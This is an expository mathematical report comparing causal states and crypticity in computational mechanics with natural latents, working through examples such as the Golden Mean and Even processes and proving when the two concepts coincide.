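# Causal states and natural latents: how the best summary for prediction differs from a summary shared by many parts

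## What are causal states and natural latents?

A causal state is a summary of a process's past that keeps everything useful for predicting its future and discards the rest. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states in 1989 in *Inferring Statistical Complexity*. *A Computational Mechanics Reading List* gives this as the first paper in computational mechanics, the study of how processes store and use information about their own history.

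A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common, and whose value one can work out from any single part. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea to find out when one mind's concepts will translate into another's. Causal states concern sequences in time, while natural latents concern any collection of parts, at different times or in different places. Both definitions use a few measures from information theory.

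### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a random variable X, or H(X) for short, measures how uncertain one is about its value:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The sum runs over all the values x that X can take, and the result is in bits. Shannon showed that entropy is also the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions per trial needed to find out the values of X over many trials. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin with two heads has none, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

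The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and writes down the result. If the friend never makes a mistake, the entropy of the coin given the note is 0 bits. If the friend writes the wrong side one time in ten, it is 0.47 bits. When H(X|Y) is zero, X is a function of Y, so anyone who knows Y can work out X.

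Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unreliable note gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin gives the same amount of information about the note. It is zero only when the two variables are independent.

Two variables that share information may share none once we know a third. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it twice. The two flips share 0.32 bits of information, because a head on the first flip makes it likely that the coin favours heads, and so that the second flip will be heads too. But if we already know which coin it is, the first flip doesn't help us predict the second. The flips are conditionally independent given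 the coin, which we write as I(X1;X2|L) = 0, where X1 and X2 are the flips and L is the coin.

### Causal states

In computational mechanics, a process is a random sequence of symbols, one per time step, that extends infinitely in both directions. The basic theory covers stationary processes, in which the probability of any given string of symbols does not change over time. One can therefore cut the sequence at any moment into a past and a future.

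Crutchfield and Young grouped together pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future. These groups are the causal states. Someone who wants to predict the future can remember the causal state instead of the whole past, which is infinitely long and may be mostly useless.

Consider a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Any two pasts that end in the same symbol give the same odds for what comes next, so this process has two causal states, "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1". In a sequence of fair coin flips, every past gives the same odds for the future, so there is only one causal state, and knowing the past doesn't help with prediction.

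The causal states, together with the probabilities of moving between them on each symbol, make up the process's epsilon-machine. In the sticky sequence, the machine in the state "last symbol 0" emits another 0 with probability 0.9 and stays in that state, or emits a 1 with probability 0.1 and moves to the other state. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) shows that the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so an observer who knows the state can track it indefinitely by watching the symbols. The sticky sequence needs only two states, but some simple-looking processes need infinitely many.

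Causal states screen off the past from the future, meaning that past and future are independent given the causal state. This is because all the pasts in one state give the same probabilities for the future. Causal states are also the smallest summary of the past that does this. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that any other way of sorting pasts that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states (leaving aside pasts of probability zero), and so requires at least as much memory. This result applies to predicting futures of every length, but a predictor that only needs the next few symbols can sometimes use less memory.

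Two quantities measure how much a process carries from past to future. The statistical complexity, C, is the entropy of the causal states, which is the number of bits an optimal predictor must store on average. The excess entropy, E, is the mutual information between past and future. In the sticky sequence, C is 1 bit, because the last symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and E is 0.53 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that E never exceeds C, and the difference C − E is called the crypticity.

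Crutchfield and his colleagues wanted a measure of structure that did not count randomness as structure. An older measure, Kolmogorov–Chaitin complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A random string has no description shorter than itself, so random strings score highest. In *Between order and chaos*, Crutchfield (2011) argued that the older measure therefore measures randomness, and he contrasted it with statistical complexity on simple cases. A coin that always lands heads is perfectly predictable and a fair coin is completely unpredictable, yet both have a statistical complexity of zero, because remembering past flips does not help predict future ones. Physicists have used the theory, for example, to work out from X-ray measurements how atomic layers stack in disordered crystals.

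Shalizi and Crutchfield explicitly used the word "causal" in a very weak sense, in which one state of affairs regularly leads to another with certain probabilities. The definition uses only the probabilities of the observed sequence, so one can find the causal states without intervening in the process to see what would change.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a problem about communication between two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models give identical predictions about two observable things, X1 and X2, but may explain them with quite different latents. A latent, such as the identity of the coin from the drawer, is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the worry that two theories can agree on every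 prediction and still have no internal structure in common. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can still be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

Their answer involves two conditions. The first is mediation. A latent L mediates between parts X1, ..., Xn, and is called a mediator, if the parts are independent given L. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a die of unknown bias. The rolls give information about one another only because each gives information about the bias, so the bias mediates between them.

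The second condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant over the parts, or is a "redund", if each part on its own determines its value. For example, if you cut a photograph of a bicycle into small patches and can tell the bicycle's colour from any one of them, then the colour is a redund over the patches. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund over the same parts.

Real cases rarely satisfy either condition perfectly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in each in bits. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given L. With two parts, this equals I(X1;X2|L), the information the parts still share once L is known. The redundancy error for part Xi is H(L|Xi), the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing only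 that part. It has to be small for every part, so the overall redundancy error is the largest of these values.

The coin drawer shows how these errors behave. Take the two flips as the parts, and consider three candidate latents:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, which carries no information | 0.32 bits | 0 |
| Which coin came out of the drawer | 0 | 0.47 bits |
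| A copy of the first flip | 0 | 0.68 bits |

The constant is redundant, since anyone can state its value without looking at anything, but it explains none of what the flips share. A copy of the first flip mediates, because once that flip is fixed, it has no uncertainty left to share with the second. But the second flip predicts the first poorly, so the copy fails redundancy. Adding information to a latent can help it mediate but can also make it less redundant. A natural latent has to contain exactly what the parts share, and for many systems no such variable exists.

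Whether something is a natural latent also depends on how the system is divided into parts. The coin's identity fails redundancy over single flips because one flip is weak evidence about which coin it is. But if someone flips the coin 1,000 times and treats the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts, either part is enough to identify the coin with near certainty, and the parts are still independent given the coin. The coin's identity is then a natural latent to a very good approximation. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same regrouping for their die.

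The best-known physical example of a natural latent is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, the parts are separate chunks of gas, each tiny compared with the container but large enough to hold a great many molecules. We may be quite unsure how hot the gas is before measuring it, but any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and all the chunks give nearly the same estimate, so temperature is approximately redundant. Temperature also approximately mediates between the chunks. The chaotic motion of the molecules scrambles fine detail, so once we know the temperature, the exact arrangement of molecules in one chunk is almost no help in predicting the arrangement in another. The chunks must be some distance apart because neighbouring chunks affect each other directly. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive case and do not calculate the errors,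 so they do not show how well a real gas fits the definition.

Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses exactly when hers is natural over X1 and X2. If hers is not natural, Bob could have chosen a latent for which the translation fails. The result also holds approximately when the errors are small. It assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, divide the world into those two parts in the same way, and use latents that each mediate between the parts.

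### The alternating sequence under both definitions

The simplest process for comparing the two ideas is the sequence 0101..., which alternates forever. For the process to be stationary, an observer who arrives at any given moment must be equally likely to find a 0 or a 1. The only uncertainty is therefore the phase, meaning whether the symbol just before the cut is a 0 or a 1.

Every past that ends in 0 leads to the future 1010..., and every past that ends in 1 leads to 0101..., so there are two causal states. Each has probability one half, so C is 1 bit. The epsilon-machine alternates between them with no randomness. Crutchfield discusses the same process with heads and tails in place of 1 and 0, and he adds a third state for an observer who has not seen any symbols yet. The first symbol gives that observer 1 bit of information, as a fair coin flip would, and every later symbol is predictable.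 The observer leaves this third state after one symbol and never returns, so the state adds nothing to C.

The phase is also an exact natural latent over the past, X1, and the future, X2. Wentworth and Lorell's definition allows this choice because its parts can be any variables, including stretches of time. The mediation error is 0 because the phase completely determines both past and future, leaving no uncertainty for them to share. The redundancy error is also 0 because the last symbol of the past is enough to determine the phase, and so is the first symbol of the future.

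The past and future of this sequence share exactly 1 bit, and an optimal predictor has to store the same amount, so C equals E. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that the same holds for any process that repeats with a fixed period p, where both quantities equal log₂ p. For example, a sequence that repeats every four symbols has four possible phases, so its past and future share 2 bits.

The match between the two ideas is less obvious for a process with some randomness, because a causal state is a function of the past that need not be recoverable from the future, while a natural latent must be recoverable from either. Whether the best summary of the past for predicting the future is always a natural latent, and how far it can fall short when it is not, bears on the claim that optimal predictors, including AI systems, will converge on natural abstractions. These are concepts that many different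 minds would arrive at by studying the same world.

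## Which of the natural-latent conditions does a causal state meet?

To compare the two definitions on any process, take the past as one part and the future as the other, and let the latent be the predictive causal state, S+. It is a natural latent over past and future if three quantities are zero:

- the mediation error, I(past; future | S+)
- the redundancy error on the past, H(S+ | past)
- the redundancy error on the future, H(S+ | future)

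The mediation error and the error on the past are zero for every process. The error on the future depends on the process and can be almost as large as the entropy of the causal state.

### Mediation, and redundancy on the past

Causal states screen off the past from the future, so for every process:

Pr(past, future | S+) = Pr(past | S+) × Pr(future | S+)

Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009), in *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, call this property shielding. Shielding is the same condition as mediation, so the mediation error is exactly 0 bits, no matter how random the process is or how long its memory is.

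The redundancy error on the past is zero because the whole past determines S+, the class it belongs to.

These two conditions are easy to meet. The whole past, used as a latent, meets both, as did the copy of the first flip in the coin drawer. A causal state can fail the condition that the copy failed, if the future is poor evidence about the state.

### Redundancy on the future: crypticity

H(S+ | future) is the uncertainty about the causal state that remains after seeing the entire future and none of the past. It has a simple formula that follows from the two zeros above.

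Consider the information that the future shares with the past and the state taken together. The chain rule for mutual information lets us split it in two ways:

I(past, S+; future) = I(past; future) + I(S+; future | past)

I(past, S+; future) = I(S+; future) + I(past; future | S+)

The last term of the upper line is zero because the past determines the state. The last term of the lower line is the mediation error, which is also zero. So the state shares as much information with the future as the whole past does, and I(S+; future) = I(past; future) = E, the excess entropy.

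Mutual information is also a difference of entropies, so I(S+; future) = H(S+) − H(S+ | future). Since H(S+) is the statistical complexity C, we get:

H(S+ | future) = C − E

This quantity is the crypticity, χ. Because the error on the past is zero, the crypticity is the whole redundancy error of a causal state over past and future.

The name comes from *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009), which compares a scientist building a model from measurements to a codebreaker trying to recover a message from an encrypted stream. The process stores C bits of information, but its past and future share only E bits.

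Papers define crypticity differently. In 2009 Crutchfield and his colleagues used it for the sum of two terms, the uncertainty about the predictive state given the future and the uncertainty about its time-reversed counterpart given the past. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues, 2011) defines it as only the first of these, the forward term H(S+ | future). In this report crypticity means the forward term, because it measures how far S+ falls short of a natural latent.

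### The link to retrodictive causal states

The formula for crypticity is hard to use directly because it involves the infinitely long future. A theorem from 2009 replaces the future with a much smaller variable.

We can also group futures by the pasts they make likely. Two futures belong to the same retrodictive causal state, S-, if every possible past has the same probability given either future. Everything above then holds with time reversed, so S- is a function of the future, it mediates between past and future, and its redundancy error on the past is H(S- | past) = C- − E, where C- is the entropy of S-.

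The theorem is that the excess entropy equals the information the two kinds of state share:

E = I(S+; S-)

To see why, recall that once we know S-, the rest of the future gives no further information about the past. S+ is a function of the past, so the rest of the future gives no further information about S+ either. That means H(S+ | future) = H(S+ | S-). Subtracting both sides from C gives E on the left and I(S+; S-) on the right. It follows that:

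χ = H(S+ | S-) = C − E

The crypticity is therefore the uncertainty about the best summary for prediction that remains for someone who has the best summary for retrodiction.

Crutchfield and Ellison (2010) showed in *The Past and the Future in the Present* that shortening the proof by replacing the past with S+ and the future with S- in the formula for E leads to errors if done carelessly. A single infinite future typically has probability zero, while a causal state typically has positive probability, so one cannot replace the other in an entropy. The entropy of an infinite future is also usually infinite, which makes subtraction meaningless. They therefore proved the result for finite blocks of past and future and let the blocks grow. Their strict proof covers processes that have finitely many causal states in each direction and whose state an observer can identify with certainty after finitely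 many symbols. They expect the equality to hold more widely but did not prove it.

The forward and reverse errors can be quite different. Ellison and colleagues work out an example called the random insertion process. It generates a random bit and, if the bit is 1, outputs another 1. If the bit is 0, it inserts another random bit and then outputs a 1. When both random bits are fair, C is 1.52 bits, C- is 1.85 bits and E is 1.25 bits. The redundancy error is therefore 0.28 bits for the predictive state and 0.60 bits for the retrodictive state. Both states mediate perfectly, but the predictive state is much closer to being a natural latent. The sum of the two errors, 0.88 bits, is the number of bits beyond E needed to store both states at once, but it doesn't show how much the errors differ.

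### A worked example: the Golden Mean Process

The Golden Mean Process generates sequences of 0s and 1s in which every 0 is followed by a 1. After a 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The process is named after the golden ratio because the number of permitted strings grows by close to that factor with each extra symbol.

Take p = 1/2, so that a fair coin flip follows every 1. There are two causal states:

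- State A: the last symbol was 1, so the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
- State B: the last symbol was 0, so the next symbol is certain to be 1.

(Ellison and colleagues use the same letters. Their transition matrices agree with these labels, but one passage of their prose has them the other way round.)

The process always goes from B to A, but it goes from A to B only half the time, so it spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. The entropy of that split is C = 0.9183 bits.

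Now suppose we see only the future and want to know the state at the cut. If the future starts with 0, the last symbol of the past cannot have been 0, so the state was A. If the future starts with 1, either state is possible. The probabilities are:

| | Future starts with 1 | Future starts with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| State A (past ends in 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State B (past ends in 0) | 1/3 | 0 |

Two thirds of futures start with 1 and leave A and B equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The remaining third start with 0 and leave no uncertainty. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.6667 bits.

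Reading further into the future doesn't help. Once the process emits a 1, it is in state A, whichever state it was in before, so the odds for everything after that are the same. Any future that starts with 1, such as 1011... or 1101..., therefore leaves the original state completely undecided, even if we could see all of it.

The crypticity is therefore 0.6667 bits, and E = 0.9183 − 0.6667 = 0.2516 bits. The theorem gives the same value. The retrodictive causal states are "the future starts with 1" and "the future starts with 0", so the table above is the joint distribution of S+ and S-. S+ and S- each have an entropy of 0.9183 bits, and the table's three equally likely cells give a joint entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.5850 bits. The mutual information between S+ and S- is therefore 0.9183 + 0.9183 − 1.5850 = 0.2516 bits.

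Ellison and colleagues give the crypticity of this process as about 1.3334 bits, because they add the forward and reverse terms. The two are equal here, since the process has the same statistics when run backwards. The general formula they print for it, H(p)/(2 − p), is the forward term alone. In this formula H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The matching formula for the statistical complexity is C = H(1/(2 − p)), and the two together show how the process changes with p:

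| p | C (bits) | E (bits) | Crypticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.439 | 0.013 | 0.426 |

At p = 0, a 0 follows every 1, which gives the alternating sequence, whose phase is an exact natural latent. As p rises, 0s become rarer, and a future that starts with 1 becomes weaker evidence that the past ended in 0. At p = 0.9, an optimal predictor has to store 0.439 bits, and 97% of that information can't be recovered from the future. The predictor still needs the state, because in state B the next symbol is certain to be 1.

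The hidden share can approach 100% but never reach it. If E were zero, past and future would be independent and all pasts would give the same odds for the future, so there would be only one causal state and no hidden information.

### Why the best predictor stores bits that the future does not share

The smallest possible predictor can hold more information than past and future have in common. Mahoney and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the causal states' predictions, in answer to the objection that a minimal predictor should not need more information than it will use. Each causal state has its own distribution over futures, but these distributions often assign probability to the same futures. An observer who sees one of these shared futures can't be sure which state came before it. Crypticity measures the amount of overlap.

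In the Golden Mean Process, states A and B differ in the probabilities of the next symbol, which are exactly what a predictor needs. A predictor that merged A and B would always forecast a 1 with probability 2/3, which is wrong in both states. But the next symbol is only one sample from the current state's probabilities, so it usually isn't enough to determine them.

Some processes with high crypticity can be generated by machines that use much less memory than the causal states require. An observer cannot track the hidden state of such a machine by watching the symbols, so to predict with it, the observer has to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Mahoney and colleagues point out that the causal states are distributions of this kind, so an observer who predicts with the smaller machine still needs the extra memory.

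The extra information in S+ is about the past. Mahoney and colleagues show that the predictive causal state is better than the retrodictive one at guessing the past, and that its advantage over long stretches equals the crypticity. This is because S+ is a function of the past itself, whereas S- contains only what the future can show about the past. In the Golden Mean Process, S+ determines the last symbol of the past, while S- leaves 0.6667 bits of uncertainty about it.

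There is a limit to how large this error can get when a process has a short memory. Suppose the odds for the next symbol depend only on the last R symbols. The causal state is then a function of those R symbols, so someone who sees only the future can't be more uncertain about the state than about the symbols. Ellison and colleagues prove that a stationary process is as hard to guess backwards as it is forwards. Each of the R symbols therefore adds the same amount of uncertainty, which is the entropy rate h, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past. This gives:

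χ ≤ R × h

The Golden Mean Process has R = 1. Its next symbol carries 1 bit of uncertainty in state A and none in state B, so h is 2/3 of a bit, and its crypticity is as high as the bound allows. Mahoney and colleagues show that crypticity also reaches the bound in all one-dimensional spin chains, which are physics models of a row of small magnets, each interacting with neighbours up to R places away. The bound also implies that a causal state can be cryptic only if the process has both memory and randomness.

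Crypticity is easier to calculate from a model than to estimate from data. Ellison and colleagues start with the epsilon-machine and reverse its arrows, using Bayes' rule to find the new probabilities. They read the future backwards towards the cut, tracking the probabilities of the original causal states. For the Golden Mean Process, these probabilities at the cut show either that the state is certainly A or that A and B are equally likely, and averaging the uncertainty in the two cases gives the crypticity. Before 2009 there was no direct way to get E from an epsilon-machine, except for spin chains. Ellison and colleagues compared their exact values of E with the usual estimates from observed sequences and found that the estimates can converge too slowly to be practical, even for processes with very few causal states. Underestimating E makes a causal state look more cryptic than it is.

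### Existence, choice of parts and change over time

One difference between the two definitions, even when the errors are zero, is that every process has causal states but some have no natural latent. Causal states always exist because one can group any process's pasts by the odds they give for the future. Wentworth and Lorell show that two parts have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be worked out from either part alone, with the same answer each time, and the parts are independent given its value.

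The Golden Mean Process has no natural latent over its past and future for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose it had one, which could be calculated from either the past alone or the future alone. Given causal state A, past and future are independent, so the two calculations can always agree only if the latent has a single value in that state. The same holds for B, the other causal state. But a future that starts with 1 can follow either state and doesn't reveal which, so the two values must be equal and the latent must be constant. A constant explains none of the information that past and future share, so its mediation error is all of E, or 0.2516 bits at p = 1/2.

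Causal states and natural latents are also minimal in different senses. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the smallest optimal summary among ways of sorting pasts. A natural latent is minimal among all mediators, including those built from the future, such as the retrodictive state S-. If S+ were natural, it would have to be a function of S-, and H(S+ | S-) would be zero. The crypticity therefore also measures, in bits, how far S+ is from being a function of S-, and this limits how well one predictor's state translates into another's latent.

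The causal state falls short by the same C − E bits under the version of the redundancy condition in the post *calculating natural latents via resampling*. That version requires any one part to give about the same information about the latent as all the parts together, which allows a latent that even all the parts together don't determine. But past and future together determine S+ completely, so for the future alone to do as well, it would have to determine S+ too.

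A causal state is defined at one moment in time and treats the past and future differently. Swapping them turns the predictive state S+ into the retrodictive state S-, which can have a different entropy and take a different number of values. The random insertion process, for example, has three predictive states and four retrodictive ones. The definition of a natural latent treats all the parts of a system alike, so their order doesn't matter, but someone has to choose those parts. For a causal state, choosing the moment is enough to divide the process into past and future, and in a stationary process every moment is statistically the same.

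Finally, causal states come with a rule for moving from one cut to the next, since the current state and the next symbol fix the next state:

H(S+ at the next cut | S+ now, next symbol) = 0

This property is called unifilarity. In the Golden Mean Process, a 1 leads to state A and a 0 leads to state B. The epsilon-machine is the unique smallest unifilar model of a process. Shalizi and Crutchfield call computational mechanics "computational" because the machine shows how a process stores information and how new symbols and the passage of time transform that information.

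The definition of a natural latent picks out a variable for one fixed set of parts, such as the temperature shared by chunks of gas, and gives no rule for how that variable will change. One can look for a natural latent at each cut of a process, and in the alternating sequence this gives a phase that flips at every step. But the flipping is a property of that sequence, and predicting it requires a model of how the process moves from one moment to the next. The epsilon-machine already contains such a model.

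## When is a causal state also a natural latent?

Of a causal state's three errors, only crypticity can be nonzero, so a causal state with zero crypticity is an exact natural latent over past and future. We prove below, using a theorem about mediators and redunds, that any natural latent over a process's past and future is the causal state with its values relabeled. So if the causal state is cryptic, no other variable is a natural latent either.

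### A mediator determines every redund

Let M be any mediator over two parts, X1 and X2, and let R be any redund over the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that M determines R. They use diagrams that also handle approximate cases, but the exact case needs only one line:

H(R | M) = I(R; R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) = 0

The first equality holds because the information a variable shares with itself is its entropy. The inequality holds because R is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, and taking a function of a variable never increases the information it shares with anything else. The last equality is the definition of mediation. With more than two parts, the same argument applies to any two of them.

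For example, suppose some variable explains everything the patches of the bicycle photograph have in common. Its value must then determine the bicycle's colour. Otherwise the colour would be uncertain even when we knew the value, and since every patch shows the colour, the patches would still give information about one another.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. By the theorem, every mediator determines it and it determines every redund, so it is the smallest mediator and the largest redund. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, so they can differ only in the names of their values.

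### The coincidence theorem

The theorem for past and future is:

**A process has an exact natural latent over its past and future if and only if its crypticity is zero. The natural latent is then the causal state, up to relabelling.**

It follows from the definitions and two earlier results, the theorem above and Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof that causal states are minimal. As usual, it leaves out pasts and futures of probability zero and assumes that the causal states have finite entropy.

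If the crypticity is zero, all three of the causal state's errors are zero, so S+ is a natural latent.

For the other direction, suppose that a process has a natural latent L.

1. S+ is a mediator and L is a redund, so S+ determines L.
2. L is a function of the past, so it is a way of sorting pasts. Because L also mediates, knowing which group a past belongs to is as good for prediction as knowing the whole past. Any such sorting either matches the causal states or subdivides them, so L determines S+.
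3. S+ and L therefore determine each other. The future determines L, so it also determines S+, and the crypticity is zero.

The causal state is therefore the only candidate to check when looking for a natural latent between past and future. If it fails the conditions even slightly, no other variable satisfies them exactly.

The theorem's proof also works for the process run backwards, with the retrodictive state S- in place of S+. So if the forward crypticity is zero, a natural latent exists, S- must also be a relabelling of it, and the reverse crypticity is zero too.

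This also follows without the theorem. Suppose the future determines S+. Once we know S+, the future gives no further information about the past. Two futures that determine the same S+ therefore give every past the same probability, so they belong to the same retrodictive state. This means S+ determines S-, so H(S- | S+) = 0.

It follows that C = C- = E whenever a natural latent exists, so a process can't have one if prediction and retrodiction require different amounts of memory. Equal amounts don't guarantee one. The Golden Mean Process has the same statistics in both directions, but it has no natural latent because it is cryptic in both.

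### A test on the machine

Crypticity involves the entire future, but one can tell whether it is zero by checking the epsilon-machine one arrow at a time. Mahoney and colleagues call a machine co-unifilar if it is unifilar backwards, so that the next state and the symbol just emitted fix the previous state:

H(S+ now | symbol emitted, S+ next) = 0

A machine's crypticity is zero exactly when the machine is co-unifilar, which means that no state in its diagram has two incoming arrows that carry the same symbol and come from different states.

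A co-unifilar machine with finitely many states has no crypticity because the symbols after the cut determine the state at the cut. If an observer starts reading at the cut without knowing the state, their uncertainty about the current state shrinks towards zero as more symbols arrive. Once they know the current state, co-unifilarity lets them work backwards through the symbols they have read to find each earlier state, including the one at the cut.

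Suppose instead that two states can both emit a 1 and move to the same state, as A and B do in the Golden Mean Process. If the cut falls just before that 1, even the whole future is not enough to determine which of the two states the process was in.

The formal proof uses a sequence of approximations from Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*. The k-th approximation is the uncertainty about the state at the cut for someone who knows the next k symbols and the state that follows them:

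χ(k) = H(S+ at the cut | next k symbols, S+ after k steps)

They showed that χ(k) never decreases as k grows, that it tends to the crypticity, and that if χ(1) is zero, χ(k) is zero for every k. Co-unifilarity is the condition χ(1) = 0, so checking single steps is enough to tell whether the crypticity is zero.

Every periodic process passes the test. Its machine is a single loop, in which each state has one arrow in and one arrow out, and its natural latent is the phase. Identifying the phase may take several symbols. In the sequence 0001 0001..., the symbol after two 0s in a row can be 0 or 1, but any three symbols in a row fix the phase. Past and future share the phase even if the process looks different in reverse, as when 123123... becomes 321321....

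The test is much harder to pass when the causal state is just the last symbol, as it is in the sticky sequence. All the arrows into the state "last symbol was 0" carry a 0, so to pass the test they must all come from the same state. If every state meets this condition, and the process can get from any state to any other, then the machine is a single loop and the process is periodic. So a process of this kind with any randomness has no natural latent.

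### The Even Process

Other random processes do have exact natural latents. A well-known one is the Even Process, which generates 0s and 1s so that every unbroken run of 1s has even length. Its machine is almost the same as the Golden Mean machine:

| Arrow | Symbol in the Golden Mean Process | Symbol in the Even Process |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1 |
| B to A | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the two arrows out of A are equally likely in both machines. The machines differ only in that the symbols on these two arrows are swapped. The swap doesn't change how often the process visits each state or how random its next move is, so the two processes have the same statistical complexity, 0.9183 bits, and the same entropy rate, 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

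The swap does change the crypticity. In the Golden Mean machine, two arrows labeled 1 lead into A, one from A itself and one from B. In the Even machine, the arrows into A have different labels, 0 from A and 1 from B, and only one arrow leads into B. The Even machine is therefore co-unifilar, so its crypticity is zero and E = C = 0.9183 bits. The excess entropy of the Golden Mean Process is only 0.2516 bits.

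The natural latent of the Even Process is whether the number of 1s between the last 0 and the cut is even or odd. If it is even (including zero), the process is in state A, and if it is odd, the process is in state B. Adding the number of 1s between the cut and the next 0 gives the length of a complete run, which is always even, so the two numbers are either both even or both odd. The past and the future therefore each determine the latent. The latent also mediates between them, because it fixes the causal state.

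Mahoney and colleagues gave a shorter explanation in 2009, but it is wrong as stated. They wrote that the state is A if the next symbol is 0 and B if it is 1. A 0 does show that the state is A, but a 1 can follow either state, because A emits a 1 half the time. When the next symbol is 1, identifying the state requires the length of the whole run of 1s.

After one symbol of the future, an observer is as uncertain about the state in the Even Process as in the Golden Mean Process. The difference comes from what happens next. In the Golden Mean Process the uncertainty stays at 0.667 bits for ever. In the Even Process an observer remains in doubt only until the first 0 appears, and the average uncertainty falls as follows:

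| Symbols of the future seen | Uncertainty about the state (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.001 |

No fixed number of symbols is always enough, because a run of 1s can be arbitrarily long. The latent is exactly natural only over the infinite past and future.

A process's memory length is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a natural latent. In the Golden Mean Process, the odds for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol, while in the Even Process they can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. Mahoney and colleagues write that researchers used to treat the Even Process as an example of an intractable process and the Golden Mean Process as one of the simplest, and that ranking them by crypticity reverses the order.

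### A graph test for what past and future share

When the causal state is cryptic, past and future may still have something exactly in common. To find it, we can draw a graph with a dot for each predictive state and each retrodictive state. A line joins a predictive state to a retrodictive state if the two occur at the same cut with positive probability. This graph may have several connected components, which are groups of dots linked by paths along the lines.

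The component that the process is in at the cut is the largest redund over past and future. It is a redund because the past determines S+, the future determines S-, and S+ and S- each determine the component. It is the largest because it determines any other redund R. Both S+ and S- are mediators, so each determines R. Two joined states must give the same value of R, because they can both describe the same cut. The lines connect all the states in a component, so R has the same value throughout it, and the component determines R.

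A natural latent exists if and only if the graph is a perfect matching, in which each predictive state is connected to exactly one retrodictive state and vice versa. By the coincidence theorem, S+ and S- determine each other whenever a natural latent exists, so the graph is a perfect matching. Conversely, if the graph is a perfect matching, S- determines S+, so the crypticity is zero and a natural latent exists.

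In the Even Process, each of the two predictive states is matched with exactly one of the two retrodictive states. In the Golden Mean graph, three edges connect all four states into a single component, so past and future have no fact exactly in common, even though they share some information.

The test depends only on which pairs of states are possible, so the exact probabilities matter only for working out which pasts and futures belong to the same state. For example, the Even Process has a natural latent whenever state A emits a 0 with probability strictly between 0 and 1.

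### Two older measures of common information

Information theorists studied the same structure long before anyone defined natural latents. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked how much two variables X and Y have explicitly in common. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) describes their measure in terms of two observers who can't communicate. One sees a long series of values of X, and the other sees the matching values of Y. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest number of random bits per pair that both can extract and agree on. It equals the entropy of the connected component in a graph like the one above, for the values of X and Y. When X and Y are the past and future, the dots in the graph have to be causal states.

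Wyner's common information, from 1975, concerns mediators instead. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) defines it as the smallest amount of information that a variable U can carry about X and Y together when U must make X and Y conditionally independent.

For any X and Y, the Gács–Körner measure is at most the mutual information, and Wyner's is at least the mutual information. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives the condition for all three to be equal, which is that the component of the graph makes X and Y independent. In other words, the component has to be a natural latent. For a process, S+ is a mediator that carries C bits, so the quantities line up as follows:

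largest redund ≤ E ≤ Wyner's common information ≤ C

The chain gives another proof of the harder half of the theorem. If past and future have a natural latent, the two middle quantities and the largest redund are equal, and the component's label is the natural latent. Because causal states are minimal, S+ is then a function of that label, so Wyner's measure equals C.

The post *two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects the two measures to natural latents, matching zero mediation error with Wyner's condition. It also covers the weaker redundancy condition from the post on resampling, which allows noise in the latent. A theorem in Csiszár and Körner's textbook shows that a latent that meets this condition carries no information about the parts beyond what the Gács–Körner component carries. If such a latent also mediates, the component must mediate by itself, because the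 rest of the latent is noise unrelated to the parts. Weakening redundancy therefore doesn't give any more processes an exact natural latent.

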